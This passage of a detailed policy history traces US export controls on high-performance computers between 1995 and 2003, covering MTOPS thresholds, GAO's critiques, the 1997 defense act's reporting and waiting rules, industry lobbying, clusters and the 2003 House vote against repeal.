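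He also argued that the market since 1995 provided the best evidence. Manufacturers had by then sold thousands of computers between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, and a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000. His staff had found websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering many computers, including some above 2,000 MTOPS. These figures support the forecast that fast computers would become common. But calling computers "uncontrollable" justifies a threshold only if a weapons program could easily get one without anyone noticing, and the figures don't measure that.

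GAO and Commerce also disagreed about foreign availability. In its companion report, GAO found that no American manufacturer had reported losing a sale in Tier 3 to a foreign competitor. Commerce called foreign availability an outdated Cold War concept, although as recently as that March, it had told Congress that control levels should be above the level of foreign availability. Reinsch conceded that GAO was probably right under the legal definition but said it had asked the wrong question. He argued that a weapons program might need only five or ten computers, so it didn't matter whether a foreign company could compete with IBM.

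The two sides agreed that American companies dominated the market but disagreed about whether the United States could keep track of American computers once they were abroad. GAO's own interviews support Commerce on this point. Foreign officials told GAO that they did not enforce American re-export rules on computers that had left the United States without a license. Computers could go to Tier 1 countries without a license, so governments there would not enforce American limits on re-exporting them.

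GAO's second objection was that nobody had assessed how countries of concern might use the computers. Commerce and Defense had asked Goodman and colleagues to do this, but the government did not have enough data, so the researchers studied American applications instead. Defense insisted that it had considered the risks in 1995, but GAO found no analysis of how particular countries would use the machines. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had already collected information on how high-performance computers could help foreign nuclear programs, and Commerce acknowledged that officials had not used it.

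In a study finished in June 1998, the Energy Department found that fast computers would help China's nuclear program most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. India and Pakistan could by then make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, because they had collected data from their nuclear tests that May.

Reinsch said that the administration had first asked what it could control and then looked at the security risks. Harold Johnson, who presented GAO's findings, thought the risks should come first, since there is no point in controlling a harmless machine. The order wouldn't matter if officials had done both analyses, because a threshold needs both a real danger and a workable control. Reinsch's argument is strong for computers below the lower bound. Selling them might well be dangerous, but a license requirement would do little to stop a determined buyer. His argument is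 weaker for the 7,000 MTOPS limit, which was well above the lower bound for 1995 and which officials chose using estimates of what the American military needed.

Third, GAO objected that officials had no documented reason for the 2,000-MTOPS limit on military buyers. Officials told GAO they had chosen it to be conservative and that there were no minutes of the meetings. The National Security Council declined to meet with GAO. When Cochran asked whether pressure from the computer industry explained the limit, Johnson said the industry would probably have wanted a higher one.

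The Stanford method implied that a limit of 2,000 MTOPS was too low to work. The limit could still be useful, because a license requirement can stop American companies from selling directly to a weapons laboratory, and gives prosecutors grounds to act if they do, even if the laboratory could find a similar machine elsewhere. But exporters would soon have to screen more sales. Reinsch brought a new IBM processor to the hearing that would run at well over 2,000 MTOPS by itself. IBM planned to start putting it in products in late 1999 or early 2000.

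### The 1998 follow-up

Officials had been advised to review the threshold every year, which would have made the next review due by late 1996. The follow-up study came out in April 1998, almost two and a half years after the first. The Commerce Department presented it as part of the periodic assessment of computer controls that Clinton had decided on in 1993.

*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) extended the method and asked whether the three premises still held. It concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker than in the past. There were plenty of military applications, but it had become difficult to find any that were extremely important, that countries of concern would probably pursue, and that required computers governments could still control.

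They also discussed a proposal to rate each computer at the highest speed its owner could upgrade it to, instead of its speed when it left the factory. This would deal with secret upgrades but also put many smaller machines above the limits. They reported that the government had still given them little information about which countries could use fast computers for which military purposes.

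## 1997 to 2001: Congress adds a waiting period and the threshold rises twelvefold

The Clinton administration set the 1996 limits itself, and GAO later found little written evidence for some of them. In November 1997 Congress made further increases harder by requiring the President to justify a higher threshold in a report and then wait before part of the increase took effect. Clinton still raised the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 four times between July 1999 and January 2001, from 7,000 to 85,000 MTOPS.

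### What the 1997 law required

Congress put the new rules in sections 1211 to 1215 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, the yearly law on military policy and spending. Clinton signed the act on November 18, 1997, but expressed reservations about some of its provisions in his *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (Clinton, 1997). Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces the sections as Congress later amended them.

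Under section 1211, a company that wanted to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country had to notify Commerce first. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the government's arms control agency. If any of them objected in writing within ten days, the company needed a license; otherwise, it could ship the computer.

The waiting period mainly affected computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS sold to civilian buyers. The 1996 rule had freed these sales from licensing. The act gave officials ten days to look at each buyer but did not change the license limits. Exporters still applied directly for a license to sell to military buyers.

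Section 1213 required Commerce to check on every such computer after shipment. Commerce also had to report the results to Congress each year and explain any checks it had missed. Other sections required a list of all exports above 2,000 MTOPS since January 1996, a GAO study of the risks, and a procedure for exporters to ask Commerce about questionable buyers.

The President could raise the notice level, but only after sending four congressional committees a report that covered at least three subjects:

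- how far computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries
- all potential military uses of computers at the new level
- the effect of those uses on US national security

The last two together resemble the analysis that, according to GAO, nobody had done for the 1996 rule.

The President could also remove a country from Tier 3 after a separate report, but the act barred removing nuclear-weapon states outside NATO, which meant Russia and China. It also barred removing countries, such as India and Pakistan, that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and whose ratification was required for the nuclear test ban to take effect.

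The inspections were a lot of work. From the day of the act through August 1999, officials approved 4,092 computers and processor upgrades for Tier 3, including 1,924 for China, according to GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999). In January 2002, a Commerce official testified that about 700 inspections were overdue, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Some were for computers that had since become too slow to be worth controlling, and the Chinese authorities had refused access to some of the more advanced machines.

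### The act came before the Cox report

Clinton signed the act before the House created the Cox Committee, which investigated transfers of American technology to China, in 1998. The committee's public report came out on May 25, 1999, a year and a half after the signing, so McLoughlin and Fergusson are wrong to describe the act as partly a response to the committee.

The proposal was already before the House in June 1997. In *Don't Turn Back the Clock on Computer Exports* (1997), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, urged representatives to vote against an amendment by Floyd Spence, a Republican, and Ron Dellums, a Democrat. The group complained that the amendment would partly reverse the loosening that had begun in 1995, so Congress was reacting to the 1996 rule itself.

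The Cox Committee did affect later policy. The House had set it up after allegations that two satellite companies had passed technology to China, but it also looked at computers. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the committee found that Chinese buyers were linking slower American computers to get more computing power, and that the line between private and state-owned companies was too blurred to show who would use the machines. It recommended yearly threat assessments and wanted lower thresholds for China if the Chinese government did not cooperate with inspections.

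One case shows why officials worried about resellers. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer, without a license, to an institute in Changsha where the Chinese military did weapons research. The computer was back in the United States by that November.

Clinton announced the first of his four increases five weeks after the Cox report. That October, Congress responded to the report by telling the President to seek a more open inspection agreement with China, but it also relaxed the inspection requirement. From then on, whenever the President raised the notice level, the inspection level would rise with it.

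### How the wait fell from 180 days to 60

The original wait for a new notice level was 180 days. McLoughlin and Fergusson give it as six months in one place but write elsewhere that Congress cut the period from 120 days to 60. The statute's 120-day period applies only to removing a country from Tier 3, and Congress did not change it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 3680* (2000), introduced in February by David Dreier and Zoe Lofgren of California, confirms the longer figure, since it would have replaced "180" with "30" in the act. A House committee approved an amended version 31 to 0 in April, according to the U.S. Congress' *Bill Summary & Status for the 106th Congress* (2000). In May, ten senators from both parties introduced their own bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2539* (2000).

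Congress shortened the waiting period to 60 days in a defense act that became law on October 30, 2000. The change applied only to reports the President submitted from that day on. Days when either chamber is away after its final adjournment for the session don't count, so the period can't run out while Congress is gone.

This requirement is still in force, although MTOPS is no longer used and the administration it was meant to restrain has left office. In June 2017 the President delegated responsibility for the reports to the Secretary of Commerce, who therefore sent Congress the report on the 2023 increase.

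### Four increases in eighteen months

After 1997 there were two thresholds. The license level determined when an exporter needed a license, and the notice level determined when it had to tell Commerce about a sale and wait ten days. The statutory delay on increases applied only to the notice level, so the administration could raise the license level for civilian buyers as soon as it wanted.

Clinton announced the first increase on July 1, 1999 (CCIA, 1999). The rule, published on August 3 (Federal Register, 1999), raised the license level for civilian buyers from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS. The notice level and the license level for military buyers stayed at 2,000 until January 2000, when both rose to 6,500. In the autumn of 1999, a company could therefore sell a 10,000-MTOPS computer to a Chinese bank without a license, but still had to notify Commerce first.

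The next increase had the same structure. A rule the Bureau of Export Administration published in March 2000 raised the civilian level to 20,000 and delayed the rest until August 14. *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000) then set a single license level of 28,000, which ended the distinction between civilian and military buyers for the license exception (Federal Register, 2000). Separate bans on sales to weapons programs remained.

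Clinton announced the last increase ten days before he left office. The Bureau of Export Administration carried it out in *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), and McLoughlin and Fergusson give the new Tier 3 level as 85,000.

| Announced | Rule published | License level, civilian buyers | License level, military buyers | Notice level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 1999 | – | 7,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
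| July 1, 1999 | August 3, 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 from January 2000 | 6,500 from January 2000 |
| February 1, 2000 | March 10, 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 from August 14, 2000 | 12,500 from August 14, 2000 |
| August 2000 | October 13, 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 from February 26, 2001 |
| January 10, 2001 | January 19, 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 85,000 after a 60-day wait |

*Tier 3 levels in MTOPS. Where no later date appears, the administration meant the new license level to apply immediately.*

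Because of the delay, each new notice level was out of date almost as soon as it took effect. The 6,500 level took effect in January 2000, and Clinton announced its replacement on February 1. The 12,500 level took effect in the same month that Clinton announced the 28,000 level. By the time the 28,000 level took effect, Clinton had announced the 85,000 level and left office.

The license level and the notice level were easy to confuse. When GAO wrote in a draft report that the 28,000 license level had taken effect in August 2000, Commerce responded with a letter about the notice level. GAO quoted the President's letter to Congress to show that the two levels took effect on different dates.

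The civilian level doubled about every five months over the eighteen months, much faster than computers were improving. Measured from January 1996, when the 7,000 limit was set, it doubled roughly every seventeen months, close to the industry's figure of eighteen months for computing power. Much of the twelvefold increase therefore made up for three and a half years without a change. The level for military buyers rose far more, from 2,000 to 85,000.

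### A desktop computer above the notice level

By late 1999 some ordinary desktop computers were above 2,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers estimated 2,130 MTOPS for AMD's 700-megahertz Athlon processor and 2,469 for Motorola's 400-megahertz G4, according to a GAO table. Apple used the G4 in the Power Mac G4, a desktop it introduced that year and advertised as powerful enough to come under export controls.

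The rule applied to this computer, but only to some sales and for a few months. Apple could ship it to Western Europe, Japan and all of Tier 2 without a license. Sales to civilian buyers in China or Russia didn't need a license either, because the civilian threshold was 12,300, but the seller had to notify Commerce and wait ten days. Sales to Chinese military buyers required a license.

In January 2000 the notice and military thresholds rose to 6,500 MTOPS, which put the Power Mac G4 below both. Even the 750-megahertz G4 chip that Motorola expected to have by July was only 4,630 MTOPS. Before the change, the rules on paper required Commerce to inspect every Power Mac G4 that Apple sold to a Tier 3 country.

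### What the computer industry asked for

Manufacturers lobbied through the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Its members included Apple, Compaq, Dell, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Sun, as well as several trade associations. CCIA described itself as a founding member.

Intel vice president Maibach (1999) testified for the coalition before the Senate banking committee on June 17, 1999. The coalition's most urgent request was to raise the Tier 3 threshold from 2,000 to 12,300 MTOPS, the speed that mass-market computers would reach within a year. Two weeks later, Clinton announced that threshold for civilian buyers. The threshold for military buyers and the notice level rose to about half that figure six months later.

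The matching figures came from the same forecast. Officials told GAO that 12,300 MTOPS was the expected speed of a computer with eight Intel processors of a type due in mid-2000. GAO's table lists 12,251 for that machine and 6,250 for the four-processor version, which fits the 6,500 level. The coalition may not have dictated the number, but the administration relied on information from companies that wanted a higher threshold.

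The coalition also wanted a procedure that would make such requests unnecessary. Every six months, officials would look at the types of computer with worldwide sales of at least 100,000 and find the one with the most processors. If foreign companies could also make and sell such machines in volume, officials would calculate the MTOPS rating of that type when fitted with the fastest mass-produced processor. Computers up to that rating would be exempt for the next six months. A manufacturer could request an extra review if the market moved faster than expected.

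By Maibach's figures, companies sold just over 100,000 computers with room for eight processors in 1997, so the proposed cutoff was low enough to include them. An advantage of the proposal was that the threshold would have kept up with the market without a new lobbying campaign each time. But sales figures don't measure military danger, an objection that a government official raised with GAO about a similar sales-based index from Sandia National Laboratories. Other experts doubted that the sales data would be reliable.

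The industry treated each increase as temporary. CCIA (2000) called the second one a "temporary reprieve". The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports welcomed the third in *CCRE Welcomes Update of Computer Export* but said the government would soon need another increase. Its co-chair, Dan Hoydysh, argued in Computerworld's *ITI pushes further export control relaxation* that the number of foreign competitors had doubled to ten between 1998 and 1999.

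GAO was not convinced that the controls hurt American companies much. Only 6 percent of American exports of high-performance computers went to Tier 3 between January 1996 and September 1997, and the President's 1999 report gave no evidence that licenses were a significant burden. But the 6 percent figure doesn't show how much companies might have sold there under looser rules.

By early 2001 the coalition had four threshold increases and a much shorter waiting period, but it didn't have the six-monthly procedure, and the 1997 act was still in force.

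### GAO's objections to the President's reports

The 1997 act gave GAO a standard for judging each increase. In November 1999, GAO concluded that the President's first report covered two of the three required subjects but omitted the effect on national security. The report instead discussed how much the armed forces depended on a healthy American computer industry.

Defense and Commerce replied that this was the most serious security issue, because militaries used computers of every speed for nearly everything. GAO accepted that the industry mattered but pointed out that the act required them to address something else. The effect of a particular increase is hard to isolate if nearly every computer has military uses, but officials could still have discussed which countries could use the newly freed machines and for what. The Energy Department had already done this for nuclear weapons in its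 1998 study, which the President's report didn't mention.

GAO's other main complaint was that the report justified the increase by calling the computers so "widely available" that they were "uncontrollable", without defining either term. Computers with eight Intel processors had only come out that summer. Defense expected manufacturers to make millions of four- and eight-processor computers, but an industry study it had used predicted fewer than 200,000 sales of eight-processor models in 2000. Buyers also had to have the manufacturer modify a Pentium III before they could add it to such a machine. When GAO asked Commerce to define the terms, Commerce answered that they required judgment and promised only to explore whether definitions would be useful.

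In February 2000 GAO told the Senate Armed Services Committee that American engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, which military buyers in Russia and China could now get without a license. One submarine design task used a computer of about 21,000 MTOPS, just above the new civilian level of 20,000. The 85,000 level of January 2001 was higher than the starting figure for every application on GAO's list except a sonar task at 120,000.

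The reports did not improve much. According to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), the August 2000 report mentioned 22 military uses, although the 1998 study by Goodman and colleagues listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The Defense officials responsible for that part told GAO they lacked the resources to do their own study, so they had used three of the ten categories in the 1998 study. The report also said there was little danger that most Tier 2 and Tier 3 countries would make good military use of the computers. The officials based this on the same 1998 study, although its researchers had lacked the information to judge.

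The act's requirements did not stop any increase in the threshold. The President had to submit a report and wait, but the act made no one responsible for rejecting an incomplete report. Congress could have passed a law to block a new threshold during the wait, but it shortened the wait instead.

### Clusters faster than the threshold

In 1995 Goodman and colleagues left clusters out of their lower bound because the networks were too slow. Five years later GAO based its argument that the controls didn't work mainly on clusters. Commerce's technical advisers had found that people were building clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the 28,000 level, from ordinary parts that didn't need a license.

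Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, confirmed the figure in February 2000. They told GAO that clusters had become much easier to build over the past three years. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. The necessary software was widely available, some of it free on the internet, and universities around the world taught the programming. An Indian computing center that Commerce had listed as a weapons-proliferation risk was advertising its own cluster design.

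Clusters still had limits. Los Alamos scientists said they were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. The Livermore analysis suggested this would matter less in India and China, where skilled labor was cheap. Some problems can't be split among many processors, and battlefield systems may need answers faster than a cluster can give them. A control on single fast machines could still protect military uses of that kind. The President's August report acknowledged that such problems existed but did not identify them.

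The 70,000 figure may also overstate what a cluster can do. GAO warned that multiplying one machine's MTOPS by the number of machines in a cluster leaves out the time they spend sharing out work and exchanging results. Livermore estimated that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best integrated parallel computers. If that ratio applied to systems with the same rating, a 70,000-MTOPS cluster would match an integrated machine rated at about 23,000 at most, which is below the 28,000 threshold. The cluster would do much better on problems that divide easily, so the comparison with the threshold depends on what the buyer wants to compute.

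GAO faulted the administration for raising the threshold without enough evidence, while also arguing that buyers could already get around a threshold of 28,000 MTOPS. It reconciled these seemingly conflicting criticisms by arguing that an honest account of clusters in the President's reports would have revealed that the system was ineffective. The administration had mentioned clusters as one reason computing power was spreading, but it set each threshold by the speed of single machines. It chose 28,000, for example, because it expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001.

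### Proposals to replace MTOPS

Some objections to MTOPS did not concern clusters. In December 1997, officials, manufacturers and academics met under the auspices of the Defense Department to review the measure. They thought it still worked for a single processing element but found that a whole computer's performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. They recommended reviewing any such measure every two years.

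By 2000 the experts GAO consulted considered MTOPS obsolete. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how fast it could fetch data from memory or communicate with other parts of the machine. Two equally useful computers could get different ratings, and only one might need a license.

GAO agreed that the government needed a replacement but did not choose one. It collected twelve ideas from officials, laboratories and companies, some for a new measure and others for different kinds of control:

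- **Counting processors.** A license might apply from eight processors upward. Faster chips would not require a new threshold, but experts disagreed about what counts as one processor, and the count is no better than MTOPS as a measure of performance.
- **A standard test.** Officials could rate machines by Linpack, a widely used benchmark program. The result changes with the operating system, and designers could build machines to get around the test.
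- **A place on the Top 500 list.** A license would apply to any computer fast enough to rank among the world's 500 most powerful, or the top 250 or 100. The level would rise automatically as the list changed.
- **The highest speed after upgrades.** The 1998 study had already discussed this idea. Buyers could still get around it by linking machines after delivery.
- **Memory bandwidth.** A Defense official suggested controlling computers that move data unusually fast between processor and memory. These were specialized machines with sales of about 300 a year, and they could solve problems that clusters could not.

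GAO also listed controls on networking equipment and on military software, remote monitoring of exported machines, and a threshold set at the level clusters could reach. Companies around the world already made the networking equipment, and governments and companies already guarded the most sensitive software. The last idea was to develop military countermeasures, accepting that rivals would have fast computers.

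The bandwidth proposal is the most promising of these for a narrow control, because it targets the machines that ordinary parts could not replace. It would also have ended controls on most of the computers that the 1996 rule covered. GAO recommended that Commerce convene experts to compare all the ideas and that Defense determine what countermeasures the country needed. Both departments answered that they were already studying such issues, but they provided no documents when GAO asked for them.

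Two other groups wanted to drop MTOPS. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, favored protecting a few militarily decisive technologies and no longer controlling commercial products that anyone could buy. In May 2001, a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, favored ending controls on hardware performance rather than replacing MTOPS with a new unit. Citing the commission's report, McLoughlin and Fergusson write that such controls were weakening partly because clusters could handle some of the computing behind battlefield software.

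Clinton took a similar position as he left office. When he raised the level to 85,000, he also merged Tiers 1 and 2. At the same time, he said he supported ending export controls on fast computers because there was no longer a meaningful standard for them. He kept the controls because the 1997 act required them, and recommended that the next administration ask Congress to repeal the act.

GAO was as critical of this increase as of the earlier ones. In *Inadequate Justification for Relaxation of Computer Controls Demonstrates Need for Comprehensive Study* (2001), its testimony from that March, GAO acknowledged that the President's report now recognized what clusters could do. But the report again failed to cover all the military uses or their effect on security. GAO also thought the administration had given up on hardware controls without properly assessing the alternatives. Even if the controls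 no longer stopped anyone, repeal would end the requirement that companies report who was buying their machines, and officials used those reports to look for patterns of sales to weapons programs.

In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions. By then the Bush administration had raised the threshold again, to 190,000 MTOPS.

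## 2001 to 2003: a raise based on the industry's forecast

Clinton raised the Tier 3 threshold to 85,000 MTOPS shortly before leaving office and recommended ending the controls. A year later the Bush administration raised it to 190,000, mainly because manufacturers had predicted that computers of that speed would soon be common. This increase is unusually well documented because GAO interviewed the officials responsible and checked the prediction with the manufacturers.

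### From the industry's letter to the new rule

In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports wrote to Commerce to ask for a higher threshold. The Senate went further on September 6, passing a bill that effectively removed the MTOPS limits, according to CRN's *Bush Lifts Speeds Limits On Computer Exports*, but the effort stalled in the House after the September 11 attacks.

The coalition's request concerned servers built with Itanium, Intel's new 64-bit processor. Defense officials told GAO that industry representatives had predicted the market would be "flooded" with 32-processor Itanium servers in early 2002. The representatives had also described China as the important long-term market and warned that foreign competitors would capture it if the threshold stayed at 85,000.

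On December 28, 2001, President Bush notified Congress of the new level in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report on Digital Computer Exports*, citing the recommendation of the Departments of State, Defense, Commerce and Energy. The attached report repeated the forecast and listed ten companies that would make the servers.

The administration announced the decision on January 2, 2002. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2002) also lists an increase in the limit for exporting individual microprocessors, from 6,500 to 12,000 MTOPS. Once the 60-day wait ended on March 3, companies could sell computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries without a license or advance notice, although the bans on sales to weapons programs still applied.

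The Bureau of Export Administration published the rule on March 8 without first asking for public comments, saying it involved a military or foreign affairs function. The bureau initially labeled the rule "not significant" for White House regulatory review. Ten days later, its *Corrections to Rule Entitled Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2002) changed the label to "significant".

### Why 190,000

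The number follows from the forecast. *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export*, an industry statement from February 2000, gives an expected rating of 6,132 MTOPS for one Itanium processor and 23,731 for a server with four. Each of the three additional processors therefore adds about 5,866 MTOPS. Under the CTP formula, further processors add the same amount as long as they all share memory, so a server with 32 would have a rating of

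6,132 + 31 × 5,866 ≈ 188,000 MTOPS

The new threshold was just high enough to exempt this machine. Defense officials confirmed to GAO that they had based the level on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on what the military could do with the computers.

Buyers could also, in theory, reach this speed with cheaper parts. Intel calculated that 36 Pentium 4 processors would together reach about 191,988 MTOPS, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Eases Limits on Supercomputer Exports* (2002). New home computers each used one such processor. An Intel spokesman expected the new threshold to last "for the next two years or so" and said the industry would keep lobbying to end the limits. Industry lobbyists said some administration officials had resisted the increase.

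### What the ten companies told GAO

GAO contacted the ten companies and found that only Unisys was making a 32-processor Itanium server in May 2002. Some of the others planned to introduce one in 2003 or later, while some had no plans to because they saw too little software and too few customers for such a powerful server. A market research firm told GAO that companies had shipped no 32-processor Itanium servers in the first quarter of 2002. Even Hewlett-Packard, Itanium's biggest backer, had no server with more than 16 Itanium processors in August 2002, according to IT World Canada's *GAO*.

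Unisys is an American company, and its director of government affairs was one of the coalition's two chairs. The other nine included all five foreign companies on the list: Bull, Fujitsu-Siemens, Hitachi, Mitsubishi and NEC. The 1997 act required the President to report on foreign availability, but none of these five was making the server on which the forecast relied.

Commerce had not tested the forecast. Its officials told GAO that they had not done a foreign availability study because the industry had made its case informally. Senior officials later added that the department lacked the resources for such studies. Commerce had looked at the manufacturers' websites, but GAO found that they added little to the coalition's letter. Even without a formal study, Commerce could have asked ten companies what they planned to sell, which would not have taken much work.

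License data also showed little sign of an urgent problem. In 2001 Commerce received 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for sales to China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year, according to Defense.

GAO concluded that the market was small and that losing sales there would not materially hurt American manufacturers. The same figures suggest that licensing blocked very few sales. But a license let the government set conditions on where a computer was kept and how the buyer used it, although Commerce was far behind on its inspections in China.

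### The missing military analysis

The act also required the President's report to cover two other subjects, military uses and national security. According to the report, the government used computers in virtually all military work, and most of this work ran on machines below 190,000 MTOPS. The Defense Department told GAO that computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of its computing needs.

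GAO took the 98 percent figure as a reason for a careful security assessment. State thought GAO had overlooked an implication for controls in general, that if nearly all military computing runs on machines below the limit, a control on faster ones protects very little of it.

The 98 percent figure is weaker evidence about this increase than either side suggested, because it covers all computers up to 190,000 MTOPS, including those already below the old threshold of 85,000. If computers below the old threshold already met 97 percent of Defense's needs, the increase would have freed only the computers needed for one more percent. GAO's report doesn't give the percentage for computers up to 85,000 MTOPS, and a percentage of needs would not show how important the remaining applications were.

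On national security, officials argued in the President's report that fast computers were of little or no value to countries without experience using them for military purposes. They did not discuss Russia or China, although the executive branch had told Congress in 2000 that both had the expertise to use such machines for work on submarines and advanced aircraft.

In April 2001, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's weapons designers. The Defense Intelligence Agency warned that year that fast computers could reduce the need for live tests and large manufacturing operations, which would make foreign weapons programs harder to detect. These findings are good reasons to worry about fast computers, but they are weaker evidence against this increase because China could already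 buy machines rated far above 10,000 MTOPS without a license. However, a machine's effective performance can be well below its rating.

### Commerce and State defend the decision

Commerce rejected GAO's conclusion that the department had not done a thorough review. It said it had spent three years consulting its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, an industry panel, about the market and new technology. The department said it had also met with individual companies, studied their foreign competitors using public information, and talked to other departments and intelligence agencies. When GAO asked for the market analysis that Commerce said it had completed, the department provided no further documents.

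The advisory committee gave Commerce regular access to technical experts, but it was not an independent check on the industry's forecast. *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of Commerce's yearly report to Congress, mentions that industry "repeatedly urged" officials to take faster computers into account. It also cites "private sector forecasts" that foreign companies might soon sell machines above the existing thresholds. In November 2001 Commerce invited comments from industry on its foreign policy controls, but nobody commented specifically on computers.

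Commerce conceded that the market might not have developed as quickly as expected. It argued that the Itanium forecast was only part of the case, because buyers could also link ordinary computers into clusters. It also quoted GAO's 2000 conclusion that clustering had made the controls ineffective. GAO replied that clusters were still slower and harder to run, and that the higher threshold let foreign buyers avoid these problems by buying a finished machine.

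State agreed that the President's report had gaps but thought the controls could no longer work. Nuclear calculations and weapons design did not need instant results, so a buyer could run most of this work on uncontrolled computers and wait slightly longer. The American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore were themselves moving from central mainframes to networks of computers. State acknowledged that clusters often needed special software but suspected that some countries under the controls were among the best at writing it.

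A Defense study from October 2001, by contrast, found that clusters did not match the overall performance of integrated American machines and that foreign clusters did not justify lifting controls on every class of fast computer. Within the department, two senior offices thought countries of concern could build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS with commercial technology, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought these countries still faced serious obstacles to doing so.

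Officials developed the clustering justification mostly after the decision. In the President's report, they had said only that a later review would assess the effects of clustering.

### Was the increase wrong or only early?

The forecast was wrong about early 2002, but officials had to consider computers that were not yet on sale because a threshold has to last for a while. In January 2002, a builder needed 36 Pentium 4 processors to reach the threshold of 190,000 MTOPS. By 2004, the fastest ordinary desktops were rated at around 12,000 MTOPS, so roughly 16 of their processors would have been enough.

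Clusters may have reached the new level sooner. If the 70,000-MTOPS clusters of early 2000 doubled in speed every 18 months, they would have reached 190,000 MTOPS in about April 2002, a month after the new threshold took effect. But they would still have done much less useful work than an integrated machine with the same rating, except on problems that were easy to divide.

The increase probably came a year or two early, judging by the market evidence. If 2001 was typical, this did little immediate harm, since Commerce had refused only one application that year. But a control on computers can usually only delay a buyer, so raising the threshold a year or two early gives up much of what the control could achieve.

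Officials used an industry forecast to estimate what the 1995 Stanford study called the lower bound, but they never estimated the upper bound, so it is unclear whether the increase was also wrong on security grounds. If an important military application needed an integrated machine of between 85,000 and 190,000 MTOPS, the increase gave up a control that might still have worked; otherwise, it did little harm. Even an accurate forecast of Itanium sales would not have shown whether such an application existed.

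### The break with the Wassenaar level

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed in December 2000 to control computers above 28,000 MTOPS. The United States did not adopt that figure until March 5, 2002, through the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002). The rule that let American companies ship computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 took effect the next day.

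Commerce denied that the United States had abandoned the common level, arguing that American controls still began at 28,000 MTOPS and the higher figure was only the limit of a license exception. GAO answered that the legal form made no difference, because a company that does not need a license is free to export. Some other members had no license exceptions in their regulations, so their companies could not get the same treatment. This gave an advantage to American companies, which had often complained that export controls favored their foreign competitors.

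Other members complained that the United States had acted alone, and State Department officials worried that this would make it harder to reach consensus on other controls. The White House said it had consulted members, but it described the purpose as ensuring that they understood the decision.

Most of the members favored removing computers from the common list entirely, so their objection was not a demand for stricter controls. At their meeting in December 2001, the United States declined to support a European Union proposal to drop the MTOPS limit, partly because the 1997 act required the United States to use MTOPS. It urged the members to adopt a limit of 190,000 MTOPS instead. The act had not stopped any President from raising the threshold, but it helped keep a threshold in place internationally.

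The disagreement over the number ended within a year. Members agreed to 190,000 MTOPS in December 2002, and the United States adopted that level in its rules on December 10, 2003, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). American companies could then ship computers up to that speed to all but embargoed and sanctioned countries without relying on an exception.

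### The House votes against repeal

Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told GAO in July 2002 that only Congress could replace or eliminate MTOPS as the measure. In May 2003 David Dreier and Zoe Lofgren, who had tried to shorten the waiting period in 2000, proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill that would repeal the act's computer provisions. The repeal would have taken effect 120 days after the bill became law, and the President would have had to consult Congress about a replacement during that time.

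The House rejected the amendment by 217 votes to 207 on May 22. The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2004* (2003) shows that 15 members switched from yes to no during the vote and 12 switched the other way. The amendment would have passed if six of its opponents had voted for it. Duncan Hunter, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, voted against repeal. Christopher Cox, whose committee had called in 1999 for closer control of computer sales to China, voted for it.

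*Republicans Vote Down Critical Amendment to Enhance National Security* (2003), a partisan press release from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, blames the defeat on the 135 Republicans who opposed the amendment even though the Bush administration had asked for the authority. But 135 votes were too few to defeat it, so dozens of Democrats must have voted no as well. According to WTTL (2003), a trade newsletter, the result made it less likely that Congress would pass a new general export-control law that exporters could accept.

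GAO had suggested that Congress make the executive branch complete the required analyses before changing the threshold again. Congress did not act on this either, and GAO eventually closed the suggestion as not implemented. The law therefore still required officials to use MTOPS, which both government and industry considered outdated. It also still required them to write reports, which GAO had repeatedly found incomplete.

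## 2004 to 2006: replacing the formula

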